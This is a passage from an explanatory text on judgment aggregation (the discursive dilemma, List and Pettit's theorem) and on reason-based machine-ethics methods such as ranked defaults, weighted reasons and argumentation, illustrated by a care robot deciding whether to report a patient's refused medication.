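This problem is called the discursive dilemma. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in courts with several judges, and Kornhauser named it the "doctrinal paradox" in 1992. Their paper *The Many as One* gives the example of a defendant who is liable only if there was a valid contract and she broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract, and the last accepts only the breach. The defendant is liable if the judges vote on each point, but not if they vote on the case as a whole.

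The pattern is older than its name, and *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) mentions versions from 1922 and 1952. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) quotes Kornhauser and Sager's initial admission that they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" in such cases.

How often the dilemma occurs depends on the number of voters and how they tend to answer. If three nurses are each equally likely to give any of the four combinations of answers about harm and capacity, 6 of the 64 possible profiles produce it, or about 9%. Suppose instead that each of several hundred voters accepts each condition with probability 0.6, independently of the other condition and of the other voters. About 60% will accept each condition but only about 36% will accept both, so the dilemma is almost certain. If the probability is 0.8,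 about 64% will accept both, so the dilemma almost never occurs. Real answers are rarely this independent, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls it unclear whether the dilemma is a significant concern in practice.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem is not limited to majority voting. This was an early result in judgment aggregation, the study of how to combine voters' yes-or-no judgments on logically connected statements.

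The theorem applies to two or more people who judge at least two independent statements, here H (serious harm is likely) and C (the patient lacks capacity). They also judge "both H and C" and its negation, "not both". Each person's judgments are complete (she accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both a statement and its negation) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from the statements she accepts).

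List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet three conditions and still guarantee collective judgments with these properties. Universal domain requires the procedure to accept every combination of such individual judgments, and anonymity requires it to treat everyone alike. Both are familiar from the theorems of Arrow and May. The third condition, systematicity, requires the collective judgment on a statement to depend only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

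The three nurses show why. Two nurses support H, two support C, and two, Omar and Lena, support "not both". Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means that statements with equal support get equal treatment. The group must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because H and C together imply "both". If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "both", which implies H, which it has rejected.

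The same argument works for any larger odd number. With five nurses, for example, two could accept both conditions, one only H, one only C and one neither, so each of the three statements has three supporters. With an even number, half could accept both conditions and half neither. "Both" and "not both" would then have equal support, so the group would have to either accept a contradiction or leave the question open.

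As with Arrow's theorem, a practical system has to relax one of the requirements. It can drop universal domain if the nurses differ only in how worried they are. Suppose the most worried nurse accepts both conditions, the next accepts only H, and the least worried accepts neither. If they line up from most to least worried, the nurses who accept any given statement are all at one end. List showed that when an odd number of voters can be ordered this way, the majority always agrees with the median voter, whose judgments are consistent. Ines, Omar and Lena cannot be ordered this way. Ines would have to be in the middle to keep the supporters of each condition together, but she would also have to be at one end because she alone supports notifying.

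A group can also give up anonymity by letting one person decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict. Or it can give up completeness by accepting a statement only if more than two thirds support it. H, C and "not both" cannot all reach this threshold, because no consistent person accepts more than two of them. But the group may then have no answer. None of the three statements has enough support among the nurses, so the robot would have to ask someone else.

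### Four procedures for the same three nurses

Most practical procedures give up systematicity by treating some statements differently from others. Four are relevant here:

- The premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on each condition and derives the action from the results.
- The conclusion-based procedure takes a majority vote on the action alone.
- A sequential procedure takes the statements in a fixed order and follows the majority on each one, unless earlier results already settle it.
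- A distance-based procedure picks the consistent set of judgments that has the fewest disagreements with the voters' own.

| Procedure | Result | Explanation the robot could give |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Notify | Harm is likely and she lacks capacity |
| Conclusion-based | Do not notify | Most nurses opposed notifying |
| Sequential: harm, capacity, action | Notify | Harm is likely and she lacks capacity |
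| Sequential: harm, action, capacity | Do not notify | Harm is likely but she has capacity |
| Distance-based | Tie | Depends on the tie-break |

The premise-based procedure gives the fullest explanation, and the patient can challenge it by asking for a new assessment of her capacity. The conclusion-based procedure leaves the premises unspecified, as *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) puts it. If the patient's family wants to know whether the robot stayed silent because she was safe or because the choice was hers, this procedure provides no answer, since neither explanation had a majority. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that a conclusion without reasons may be enough in law but not for judgment aggregation in general.

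The sequential procedure always produces an explanation, but the explanation can contradict what a majority believes. If the nurses vote on harm and then on the action, they find harm likely and reject notifying. The system must then infer that the patient has capacity, although two of the three nurses said that she lacks it. List and Pettit describe the same problem arising over time. If a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, those votes constrain what it can say about other spending by September. A robot that keeps a record of its findings could similarly be bound by last month's vote on the patient's capacity.

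The distance-based procedure compares the four sets of judgments that the hospital's rule allows by their total disagreements with Ines, Omar and Lena. Accepting both conditions and notifying matches Ines's judgments but differs from Omar's and Lena's on one condition and the action, for a total of four disagreements. Omar's set and Lena's set also total four each, and rejecting both conditions totals five. Three sets therefore tie for the fewest disagreements, and only one of them leads the robot to notify.

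This tie depends on how many times the designer counts the action. If she counts only disagreements about the two conditions, Ines's judgments have the fewest, with two, so the robot notifies the clinician. If she lists the action twice, for instance as "notify the clinician" and "break the patient's confidence", Ines's judgments have six disagreements and the other nurses' have five each, so the robot stays silent.

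The procedures also differ in how easily a voter can manipulate them. Under the premise-based procedure, Omar can prevent the report by falsely denying that harm is likely, and Lena can do so by falsely denying that the patient lacks capacity. Omar's lie also breaks the tie under the distance-based procedure, because Lena's judgments then have three disagreements, fewer than any others, and the robot does not notify. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a nurse who cares only about the action has no reason to lie. Sequential procedures give power to whoever sets the order. A designer can make lying harder by asking about each condition separately without saying what the answer leads to, though experienced nurses will probably guess.

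Whoever writes the questions can also influence the result. Suppose one nurse thinks the harm would be serious and likely, another thinks it would be serious but unlikely, and a third thinks it would be likely but minor. If the hospital asks whether serious harm is likely, they vote no by two to one. If it asks about seriousness and likelihood separately, they vote yes on each by two to one. Splitting a condition like this can make a premise-based system notify in more cases, but never in fewer.

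### Accuracy, preferences and the right to an explanation

If a majority accepts both conditions, a majority must accept each of them. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* points out that the premise-based procedure therefore accepts whatever the conclusion-based procedure accepts. So the robot notifies at least as often when the nurses vote on the conditions. This helps when notifying is right, but it also causes more false reports. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares the procedures with ROC analysis, a standard way of weighing correct detections against false alarms.

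Suppose each of three nurses judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. As with the juries in the previous section, the majority is right about any one condition 78.4% of the time. If both conditions hold, the premise-based procedure notifies with probability 0.784², or 61.5%. A single nurse recognises both conditions with probability 0.7², or 49%, so a majority of the three supports notifying 48.5% of the time.

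| Conditions that really hold | Right action | Premise-based procedure notifies | Conclusion-based procedure notifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Notify | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| One | Do not notify | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Neither | Do not notify | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Adding nurses makes the premise-based procedure more accurate in every row. It makes the conclusion-based procedure less accurate in the top row, because 49% is below one half. A very large panel voting on the conclusion would almost never notify the clinician, even when both conditions held. If the hospital trusts its nurses to judge each condition, this is a strong argument for voting on the conditions.

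But accuracy matters only when an answer can be right or wrong. Kornhauser and Sager distinguish judgments, which appeal to a standard outside the person, from preferences, on which each person has the final say. They imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, Lisa thinks the rib restaurant does, and Jane agrees with Lisa but prefers the bistro because it is nearby. Most of the friends choose by food quality, and most think the rib restaurant's food is better, so voting on reasons would lead them to the rib restaurant. Kornhauser and Sager think this would be absurd, because two of the three want the bistro and Jane is entitled to choose by distance.

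The nurses can be wrong about the likelihood of a stroke or the patient's capacity, because these are matters of judgment. Whether the patient would rather have a reminder after lunch is her own preference, and nobody needs to examine her reasons. A single case can contain both kinds of question, so a designer may need different procedures for different parts of it.

Pettit also gives a political argument for voting on reasons. As Kornhauser and Sager describe his view, a group may impose a decision on people only if it has committed to propositions that require the decision and those people had a fair chance to contest the propositions. This condition fits the case of a patient whose confidence the robot is about to break. Kornhauser and Sager reply that a group facing the dilemma cannot be consistent about both its reasons and its conclusions, so consistency alone does not favour voting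 on reasons.

All this assumes the voters accept the rule connecting the conditions to the action. A nurse who thinks serious harm alone justifies a report might accept H, reject C and still want to notify. The premise-based procedure would count her vote against C even though she considers C irrelevant.

### When everyone agrees for different reasons

Voters can also agree on an action for incompatible reasons, like the two nurses who would both notify the clinician but disagree about whether the dose is too high or too low. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2016) argues that such agreement should not bind the group. He objects that the Pareto principle applies whether or not people share their reasons.

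Mongin considers the objection especially strong when people are uncertain and disagree about both probabilities and values. The article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident.

The same can happen with the refused pill. Suppose the patient's son and daughter both want the robot to notify the clinician. The son is 90% sure that the clinician will persuade her to take the pill, which he wants. The daughter is 90% sure that the clinician will cancel the prescription, which she wants. Each values the response he or she wants at 10 and the other at −10, and each puts the cost of breaking the patient's confidence at 1. Each therefore gives notifying an expected value of

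0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7.

The son and daughter therefore both prefer notifying to staying silent, which has a value of 0. But if we average their beliefs and their values separately, each response has a probability of 50% and a value of 0. Only the penalty of 1 for notifying remains, so notifying is worse than staying silent. The son and daughter agree only because their disagreements about facts and values cancel out. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces a family of impossibility theorems about collective choice under ambiguity to this kind of cancellation.

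Agreement for different reasons isn't always spurious. One nurse may want to notify because of the stroke risk and another because the pill could interact badly with tomorrow's anaesthetic if the patient takes it late. Both can be right, and together their reasons make a stronger case than either alone. A designer should therefore check whether the reasons could all be true at once. The same check applies to runs of a language model, which can return ten votes for N with incompatible explanations. Sher (2020), in *How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle*, goes further than Mongin and argues for taking into account the broader perspectives from which people's preferences arise.

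The discursive dilemma can also arise when everyone agrees on the conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so each condition passes by two to one, and the premise-based procedure imposes a sacrifice that all three oppose. Mongin's argument makes this result less absurd than it sounds, since two of the three employees reject each objection to the sacrifice. But the money is theirs, and whether a loss is bearable is partly a matter of preference, so their shared refusal is still some reason not to impose the sacrifice.

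### Reasons as weighted constraints

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines reasons taken from written comments. The comments come from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers say whether the poster was in the wrong. The possible verdicts are that the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, everyone is at fault or nobody is. After 18 hours, the forum adopts the verdict of the most upvoted comment.

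Munir and colleagues chose 600 posts from an archive of more than 30,000. Each post had at least 50 comments and had sharply divided its commenters. They used the language model GPT-5.1 to extract four yes-or-no judgments from each top-level comment: whether the post's writer caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologised. The model also rated each comment from 1 to 5 on five measures of quality.

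These ratings determine how much each judgment counts. For harm and intent, a comment's weight is

(justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias.

For empathy and apology, ratings for ethical principle and fairness replace the two in brackets. Weights therefore range from 2 to 50. A program called Z3 then looks for the set of answers to the four questions that contradicts the least total weight of comments. A fixed table turns these answers into a verdict. The writer is not at fault if there was no harm, and is at fault if the harm was intentional. For accidental harm, the verdict is "nobody" if the writer showed empathy or apologised, and "everyone" otherwise.

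This method is close to premise-based voting with unequal weights, although Munir and colleagues present it as an alternative to majority voting. No constraint links one question to another, so Z3 picks the side with more weight on each question. In their example, an expert comment with a weight of 50 is meant to prevail over ten poor comments with a weight of 5 each. But the ten also add up to 50, so the result is a tie, and with an eleventh the poor comments would win.

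The system's verdict differed from the forum's on 372 of the 600 posts (62%), most often because the system blamed a writer whom the forum had cleared. The study's "majority label" is the label of the highest-scoring comment, so this figure does not measure how often the system disagrees with a majority. The sample also contained only contested posts, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary ones.

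Munir and colleagues attribute the stricter verdicts to better comments, which mention what the writer left out and are less influenced by early opinion. The voting procedure may also make verdicts stricter. The writer is at fault only if there was both harm and intent, and voting on these two conditions separately finds fault at least as often as voting on the conclusion. Rerunning the system with equal weights would help separate these explanations.

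Human evaluators judged that GPT-5.1's reading matched the text in 81% of cases for 400 comments from 20 posts. They also agreed with the system's final verdict on 43 of 50 contested posts (86%), though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The evaluators did not see the forum's verdict or the system's answers to the four questions. But the paper does not say that the system's verdict was hidden from them, and people may accept a reasonable verdict that they would not have chosen themselves. The paper mentions three reviewers but also a single review per post, so it could not measure how often reviewers agreed with one another.

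Munir and colleagues describe the 86% as a consistency check, not as proof that the verdicts are morally right. It is some evidence that the verdicts are not merely quirks of the system's formulas. For a care robot, the choice of questions would be a greater concern, because none of them covers consent, which is central to whether the robot may report the patient.

### Adding exceptions instead of counting votes

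Another approach looks for rules that everyone can accept in some form, regardless of how many people support each one. *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* (Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a police robot that sees a child smoking where it is forbidden. One person wants the robot to call the police about any illegal activity, and another wants it to alert the parents if a child is responsible. Everyone agrees that it should not do both. The method follows the legal principle that a specific law overrides a general one, so it narrows the first rule to adults.

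In the care-robot case, suppose the clinician's rule is "if she misses a dose, notify me" and the patient's advocate proposes "if she misses a dose and has capacity, accept her refusal". The common ground keeps the advocate's rule and changes the clinician's to "if she misses a dose and lacks capacity, notify me". The result would be the same if nine clinicians supported the general rule and only one advocate supported the exception.

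Ozaki and colleagues set out six requirements for a common ground:

- It never recommends incompatible actions.
- It keeps all the original rules if they are already compatible.
- It contains nothing directly opposed to anyone's rule.
- Each of its rules follows from a rule that somebody proposed.
- Every proposed rule survives, at least in a weaker form.
- It adds no conditions unrelated to the disagreement, such as whether the robot's battery is low.

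Ozaki and colleagues prove that a common ground exists, and that a computer can find one efficiently, if the combined rules meet three conditions. No rule may repeat what the others already imply, the rules may not lead back to one another in a circle, and there may be no true conflict, meaning a clash that no suitable exception can remove. If the advocate's rule were "if she misses a dose, accept her refusal", it would apply in exactly the same cases as the clinician's, so neither rule could be an exception to the other. The researchers would then send the rules back and ask both people whether they had overlooked any exceptions.

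Favouring specific rules lets people propose rules strategically. An advocate who wants the robot never to report anyone could propose "if she misses a dose and is awake, accept her refusal", which is more specific than the clinician's rule but covers nearly every case. Somebody must still decide which exceptions are reasonable.

George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, apply a similar idea to preferences. Suppose one person would save a group of one adult and four children over a group of two adults, three children and three dogs, and another person would save the second group. A possible middle ground is that saving the first group is at least as good as saving the second without the dogs. This follows from the first person's preference and is compatible with the second's, since the second person may have chosen that group because of the dogs.

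But George and Ozaki prove that a middle ground may not exist. In their example, two people's preferences make sense only if each person considers a different single feature. Several middle grounds can also exist and contradict one another, so the designer has to choose between them. Even a unique middle ground may not settle the decision. In the rescue example, both people can accept the compromise and still disagree about which group to save when the dogs are there.

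## How reason-based systems reach a decision

A robot can also choose an action based on the reasons in a case, without counting anybody's answers. For the lucid patient, different reasons favour accepting her refusal (A), notifying the clinician (N) and reminding her later (R). Researchers have proposed several ways to choose one action from such reasons, including ranked rules, numerical weights, arguments that attack one another, and predictions of what the robot would later regret. All of them can end in a tie, and some can end with no action.

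### Ranked rules

Two of John Horty's default rules apply to the lucid patient, "if she refuses, accept" and "if harm is foreseeable, notify", and the robot cannot follow both. To choose, it considers each set of rules it could adopt and asks which rules would be binding if it adopted that set. A rule is binding if it passes three tests:

- The known facts, together with the conclusions of the adopted rules, make its premise true.
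- Those facts and conclusions do not rule out its own conclusion.
- It has no defeater, which here means a higher-ranked rule whose premise is true and whose conclusion rules out its own.

Horty calls a set of rules proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding once the robot adopts it.

Suppose nobody has ranked the two rules. If the robot adopts only the first, it plans to accept, which rules out notifying. Only the first rule is then binding, so the set is proper. By the same reasoning, the set containing only the second rule is proper. The set containing both is not proper because their conclusions contradict each other, and the empty set is not proper because both rules would then pass all three tests. That leaves two proper sets, one that leads the robot to accept and one that leads it to notify. If the designer ranks the second rule higher, it defeats the first, and the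 robot notifies.

If the clinician has cancelled the prescription, the second rule fails the first test and the robot accepts. Horty also allows rules about the ranking. For example, a rule could move reporting above privacy only when the patient's blood pressure is dangerously high.

Horty offers two readings of a case with two proper sets. On the first, the robot has two obligations and cannot meet both. On the second, it has a single obligation, to accept or notify, and can meet it by doing either. Neither reading determines which action the robot should take.

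Sometimes the robot's rules contain no proper set. Suppose the first rule is still "if she refuses, accept", and a higher-ranked rule is "if she is going to miss a dose, do not accept". If the robot plans to accept, she will miss a dose, so the second rule applies and defeats the first. If the robot drops the plan, it no longer expects a missed dose, so the second rule does not apply and the first is binding again. No set of these rules is stable, although each rule looks sensible by itself.

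### Learning the rules from corrections

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* adds this logic to an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a small simulated world. It can push people off the bridge by colliding with them, and other people sometimes fall into the water from the shore.

The agent starts with no moral rules. A "moral judge", which can be a person, a group or a program, watches it act. When the agent does something wrong, the judge names the duty it should have followed and the fact that justifies that duty. The agent adds this rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above every rule it was acting on at the time. If the care robot accepted the refusal and the judge replied "notify, because harm was foreseeable", the robot would learn both the rule and its priority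 from one correction.

This is an efficient way to learn, but a correction can affect more rules than the judge intended. If the robot was also following a rule about keeping its voice down at night, the new rule would outrank that one too. Conflicting corrections are a bigger problem, because the update described in the thesis adds rankings and never removes any. If one nurse ranks notifying above accepting and another later does the reverse, each rule defeats the other. The only proper set is then the empty set, so the robot acts on neither duty and carries on with its ordinary work.

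Once the agent has chosen its duties, the design handles them as either constraints or moral goals. Under a constraint, such as not pushing anyone off the bridge, the agent can continue its delivery, but a filter called a shield blocks any action that would break the constraint. Under a moral goal, such as rescuing someone, a separate network trained for rescues controls the agent until the person is safe, instead of continuing the delivery.

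If the rules leave several proper sets, the agent picks one at random so that it can still act. It picks again at every step, so an agent with an unresolved conflict could set off towards a drowning person and turn back a moment later.

### What the bridge tests showed

In the tests, the judge was a program that taught the agent to put rescuing people above not pushing them. The agent learned both rules and their ranking. The thesis then compared this agent with one trained on a single reward that combined delivery, rescue and not pushing. Both agents delivered the package in all 1,000 test runs.

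| Agent | Runs in which someone needed rescue | Rescues | People pushed off the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked reasons | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Combined reward | 874 | 874 | 0 |

The reason-based agent rescued fewer people because it often finished its delivery before anyone fell in, whereas the combined-reward agent had learned where people fell and waited there. I don't count that difference as a failure. The reason-based agent's 44 pushes are more serious. They happened in exactly the runs where the two duties conflicted, so the agent did what its ranking required. But a rescuer in this world could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. The combined-reward agent learned to wait, while the reason-based agent took the fastest route because rescue outranked everything else.

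The ranking also did not account for probabilities. In another test of 1,000 runs, the agent had to cross an occupied bridge to reach a drowning person, and each collision had a 50% chance of pushing someone in. When the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent saved 761 people and pushed 456 in. When that chance was 30%, it saved 413 and pushed 450 in. A human judge might well reverse the ranking in the second case, but the agent's rule depended only on whether somebody was in the water.

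Correct reasoning also did not guarantee useful behaviour. In a version with two bridges, where a bystander permanently blocked one, an agent trained without the shield learned to use the blocked bridge. When the shield was then switched on, the agent kept trying to enter that bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 runs. After training with the shield on, it used the other bridge and delivered every time.

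The separate parts made repairs easier. When people began falling in at a different place, both agents performed badly. The reason-based agent needed only a new rescue network, while the other had to relearn everything. Someone who reads the reason-based agent's rules can also see why it pushed those 44 people. But the tests covered only two reasons and one consistent judge, so they show little about how the method handles people who disagree.

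### Adding up weights

A system that only ranks reasons cannot easily let several weak ones outweigh a strong one. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, a 2024 conference paper by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, therefore gives each reason a numerical weight. The system adds the weights of the reasons for an option, subtracts the weights of the reasons against it, and permits the options with the highest total. If only one option has the highest total, the system requires it and forbids all the others.

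Suppose the patient's refusal counts 4 for accepting it, the stroke risk counts 3 for notifying, her wish for secrecy counts 1 against notifying, and her remark about lunch counts 2 for a reminder. The totals are 4 for accepting, 3 − 1 = 2 for notifying and 2 for a reminder, so the robot accepts her refusal.

Other facts can change a reason's weight without being reasons themselves. An undercutter reduces the weight to zero, as a cancelled prescription does to the stroke risk. An attenuator reduces the weight and an amplifier increases it. Alcaraz and colleagues consider four formulas for combining these effects, and the choice of formula can change the robot's decision. Suppose high blood pressure is an amplifier with a weight of 1. If the formula adds the amplifier's weight to the reason's weight, the stroke risk has a weight of 3 + 1 = 4, N gets 3 and the robot still accepts. If the formula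 multiplies the reason's weight by one plus the amplifier's weight, the stroke risk has a weight of 3 × 2 = 6, N gets 5 and the robot notifies.

This method always permits something, because at least one option has the highest total. If every total is negative, the robot takes the least bad option. It permits several options only if they tie for the highest total. With an amplifier of 2 and the additive formula, N gets 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, the same as A, so both are permissible. Such ties are rare with finely graded weights, and a lead of 0.1 then makes one action required and another forbidden, although no one's moral judgement is that precise.

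Sums also depend on how the designer lists the reasons. If she enters "risk of stroke" and "risk of brain damage" separately, the sum counts much the same harm twice in favor of notifying. Duplicate options can distort a Borda count in the same way.

### Estimating the weights

Alcaraz and colleagues work backwards from judged cases to find the weights, because more people could say what the robot should do in a particular case than could say whether a promise weighs 2 or 3. Their program uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with ten lists of weights and scores each list by how many of the judged cases it gets exactly right. It keeps the better lists, combines parts of them, changes some weights at random, and repeats this for 100 rounds.

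The researchers tested the program on artificial cases. A computer generated a large network of reasons and modifiers with hidden weights, then used it to produce 500 cases with five options each. The program learned from 200 of the cases and predicted which options were permissible in the other 300. It found the right set about 90% of the time when the network contained 50 considerations, and well over 80% of the time when it contained 100.

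The program's accuracy stayed above 90% when random answers replaced up to 40% of the correct ones in training. Without training, and with every consideration given the same weight, it was still right in 62% to 73% of cases, depending on the formula. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from information about which facts count for or against which options. Alcaraz and colleagues attribute 30 to 40 percentage points to the learned weights, but their tables imply a gain of only 22 to 28.

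This is encouraging for a designer who can describe the structure of her cases but not the weights. Experts still have to supply the structure, though, and they may disagree about whether a fact is a reason at all. Random errors are also easier to handle than real disagreement. If four nurses in ten consistently give privacy more weight, their answers do not cancel out. The program favours whichever weights match the most cases, so the larger group has more influence on the result.

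### Arguments that attack one another

Weights and rankings are ways to compare reasons directly. Formal argumentation, which grew out of work by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung in 1995, is instead a method for finding which arguments survive criticism. Its diagrams show each argument as a point and each attack as an arrow from the attacking argument to its target. A set of arguments is acceptable only if its members do not attack one another and every argument that attacks a member is itself attacked by some member of the set.

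In the care-robot case, "accept, because she refuses" and "notify, because harm is foreseeable" attack each other. If the robot learns that the clinician cancelled the prescription, it gains a third argument, which attacks the second and is not attacked by any other. The robot accepts the third argument and rejects the second, so it can accept the first.

Without the third argument, the result depends on how cautious the robot is. The grounded approach starts with the arguments that no argument attacks, adds those that they defend, and stops when it can add no more, so here it accepts nothing. The stable approach accepts any set of arguments that has no attacks within it and attacks every argument outside it. Here there are two such sets, one for each action.

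There may also be no stable set. Suppose the argument for A attacks the argument for N, which attacks the argument for R, which in turn attacks the argument for A. Any single argument leaves another unanswered, and in any pair, one attacks the other. This is a cycle like a Condorcet cycle, although no voters are involved.

Weights on the attacks can break such a cycle. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a user ignore attacks up to a chosen total weight, called the inconsistency budget. If N's attack on R has a weight of 1 and the other attacks are stronger, a budget of 1 lets the user ignore only N's attack. R then has no attackers and defeats A, which was N's only attacker, so N survives too. The robot now has a stable set, but the set contains arguments for two actions.

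### A patient who refuses, in numbers

Baldi and colleagues apply their method to a care robot whose patient refuses her medication. They treat two ethical principles, respect for autonomy and acting for the patient's good, as assumptions that other arguments can attack, while the rules and facts are fixed. Under these rules, the robot gives the medicine if the patient is at risk and it acts for her good, and withholds it if she refuses and it respects her autonomy. Each action produces an attack on the principle behind the other.

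Without weights, the program returns two stable sets, one for giving the medicine and one for not giving it. If the patient had not refused, it would return one set that satisfies both principles.

Baldi and colleagues then assign weights to the facts but not to the principles. The risk of physical harm gets 7 out of 10 and the strength of the refusal gets 9. An argument takes the weight of its lowest-weighted fact, so the argument for giving the medicine has a weight of 7 and the argument against has a weight of 9. Both attacks on the principles have a weight of 7, because each relies on the risk as well as the refusal. With a budget of 7, the program also returns a set that keeps both principles and supports both actions, which no robot could carry out together.

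In one example, a patient's refusal of medicine has a weight of 9 and her risk of harm has a weight of 7, which is taken to slightly favour not giving the medicine. But the 9 measures how firmly she refuses and the 7 measures how likely she is to come to harm, so comparing them requires a common scale, just as adding up scores from different ethical theories does. The patient also has reduced mental capacity, which helps to determine the risk score but does not reduce the weight of her refusal, although a hospital would usually want it to.

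Baldi and colleagues want the program to "disentangle" the conflict and leave the choice to the user, who can see what each answer would sacrifice. Two stable sets are useful for that purpose, but a robot that has to act at night with nobody on duty would still need a way to choose between them.

### Reasons under uncertainty

A robot may not know all the relevant facts. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, imagine a hospital robot that has to choose between answering a patient's call and recharging its limited battery. It doesn't know whether the call is for a glass of water or a resuscitation. If patients could mark their own calls as urgent, they might all do so.

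Baum and colleagues first describe what a robot with perfect knowledge would do. It would find the highest-ranked principles that apply, keep only the options that all of them permit, and choose the most useful of these, picking at random to break a tie. If two principles of the same rank permitted entirely different options, none would be left. The researchers suggest writing principles that avoid this, but do not say what the robot should do if it happens anyway.

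A robot with incomplete knowledge considers every situation it might be in. Each principle that would apply in a situation gives a reason for the options it permits. The strength of that reason is the probability of the situation multiplied by the importance of the principle. For each option, the robot adds up these strengths and the option's expected usefulness, then chooses the option with the highest total.

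Suppose there is a 10% chance that the call is for a resuscitation and a 90% chance that it is for water, and that fetching water would leave the robot without enough power to return to its charger. Answering urgent calls has an importance of 100, and saving power when a call is minor has an importance of 20.

| | Answer the call | Recharge |
|---|---|---|
| Support from principles | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
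| Expected usefulness | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 23 |

The robot leaves to recharge, although there is a one in ten chance that someone's heart has stopped. If the designer doubles the importance of urgent calls to 200, both options score 23 and the robot picks at random. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a rescue attempt whenever there is the slightest hope. Giving a principle infinite importance would guarantee it, but two such principles could then conflict and bring back the dilemmas that the sum had avoided.

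The sum also puts moral reasons and usefulness on one scale. In one of their examples, the first option has moral support of 18 and usefulness of 3, and the second has 10 of each. Adding favours the first by 21 to 20, while multiplying would favour the second by 100 to 54. They prefer adding because they think of reasons as forces, which physicists add, but they leave the question open.

In the framework Baum and colleagues propose, the robot considers only options that some principle supports in some possible situation. If no principle applies to a case nobody foresaw, the list of options is empty, even though morally the robot may be free to do anything. A designer can fix this by adding a lowest-ranked principle that permits every option. A clear practical benefit of the framework is that the robot can store its arguments and use them later to explain what it did. Baum and colleagues did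 not build or test the framework.

### Choosing the action the robot is least likely to regret

Another way to handle uncertainty is hypothetical retrospection, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed. Before acting, an agent imagines each way its action could turn out and asks whether, looking back, it could still defend the decision given what it knew when it acted. In 2023, Simon Kolker, Louise Dennis and colleagues adapted this for machines. Each possible outcome supplies an argument for the action that led to it, and arguments from the outcomes of other actions can attack that argument. An ethical theory determines which attacks succeed, and the system can apply several theories at once.

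A simplified version of the refused-pill case might use two theories, one under which any avoidable stroke is regrettable and one under which any broken confidence is. Suppose the risk of a stroke is 10% if the robot accepts the refusal, 6% if it reminds the patient and 2% if it notifies the clinician, but notifying the clinician always breaks the patient's confidence. The chance of a regrettable outcome under at least one theory is then 10% for accepting, 6% for reminding and 100% for notifying, so the robot reminds her.

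This version doesn't need to weigh the harm of a stroke against the harm of a revealed secret, because it treats every regret alike. A trivial breach of confidence therefore counts as much as a fatal stroke, unless the theories themselves exclude trivial breaches. At least one action always has the lowest chance of regret, so the robot can always choose an action, though two can tie.

In 2025, Kolker and colleagues extended the idea from single actions to plans. Their system looks for a sequence of actions when each step has uncertain results and several moral theories judge the outcomes. They tested it on an old puzzle about whether to steal insulin for someone who urgently needs it. The care robot also needs to plan. A reminder at noon leaves time to notify the clinician at two, so the robot should judge the reminder together with what it would do if the patient refused again.

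### Agreement among stakeholders

So far, one designer or judge has supplied the reasons. The Jiminy advisor, by Beishui Liao and colleagues, instead starts from each stakeholder's own norms, with stakeholders such as a system's manufacturer, its users and the law. Baldi and colleagues regard such advisors, which combine systems of norms with formal argumentation, as directly related to their own work.

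When the stakeholders' norms require incompatible actions, Jiminy tries three remedies in order. It first compares the stakeholders' arguments, since one may already defeat another. For example, if the family argues for notifying because the patient needs the pill, but the hospital's records show that the clinician cancelled it, the records defeat the family's argument and resolve the conflict.

If that fails, Jiminy pools the norms, which can create arguments that no stakeholder had alone. Suppose the patient's norm is that the robot may call her clinician in an emergency, and the hospital's norm is that a missed dose of blood thinner counts as an emergency. Together these norms support calling the clinician, although the patient's norms alone did not. The patient may object that she never meant "emergency" in that sense. As in the discursive dilemma, the combined premises can support a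 conclusion that some of the people who supplied them would reject.

Jiminy ranks the stakeholders only if both remedies fail, using rules that set the ranking for each case. For example, the law might come first when someone's life is in danger, and the patient when the decision concerns her privacy. If a case involves both a danger to life and the patient's privacy, and the rules do not rank the patient against the law, A and N both remain.

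## Deciding whether and where a reason-based system needs a vote

A reason-based system may finish its work on the lucid patient with two actions still permitted, accepting her refusal (A) and notifying her clinician (N). The case for adding a vote at that point runs as follows:

- The robot has to do something, since doing nothing amounts to A.
- The rules, the facts and the ranked reasons sometimes leave more than one action open.
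- Something else must then pick one.
- A voting rule can pick one, and the designer knows its properties beforehand.
- A voting rule is therefore a suitable way to pick.

### When only one action is open

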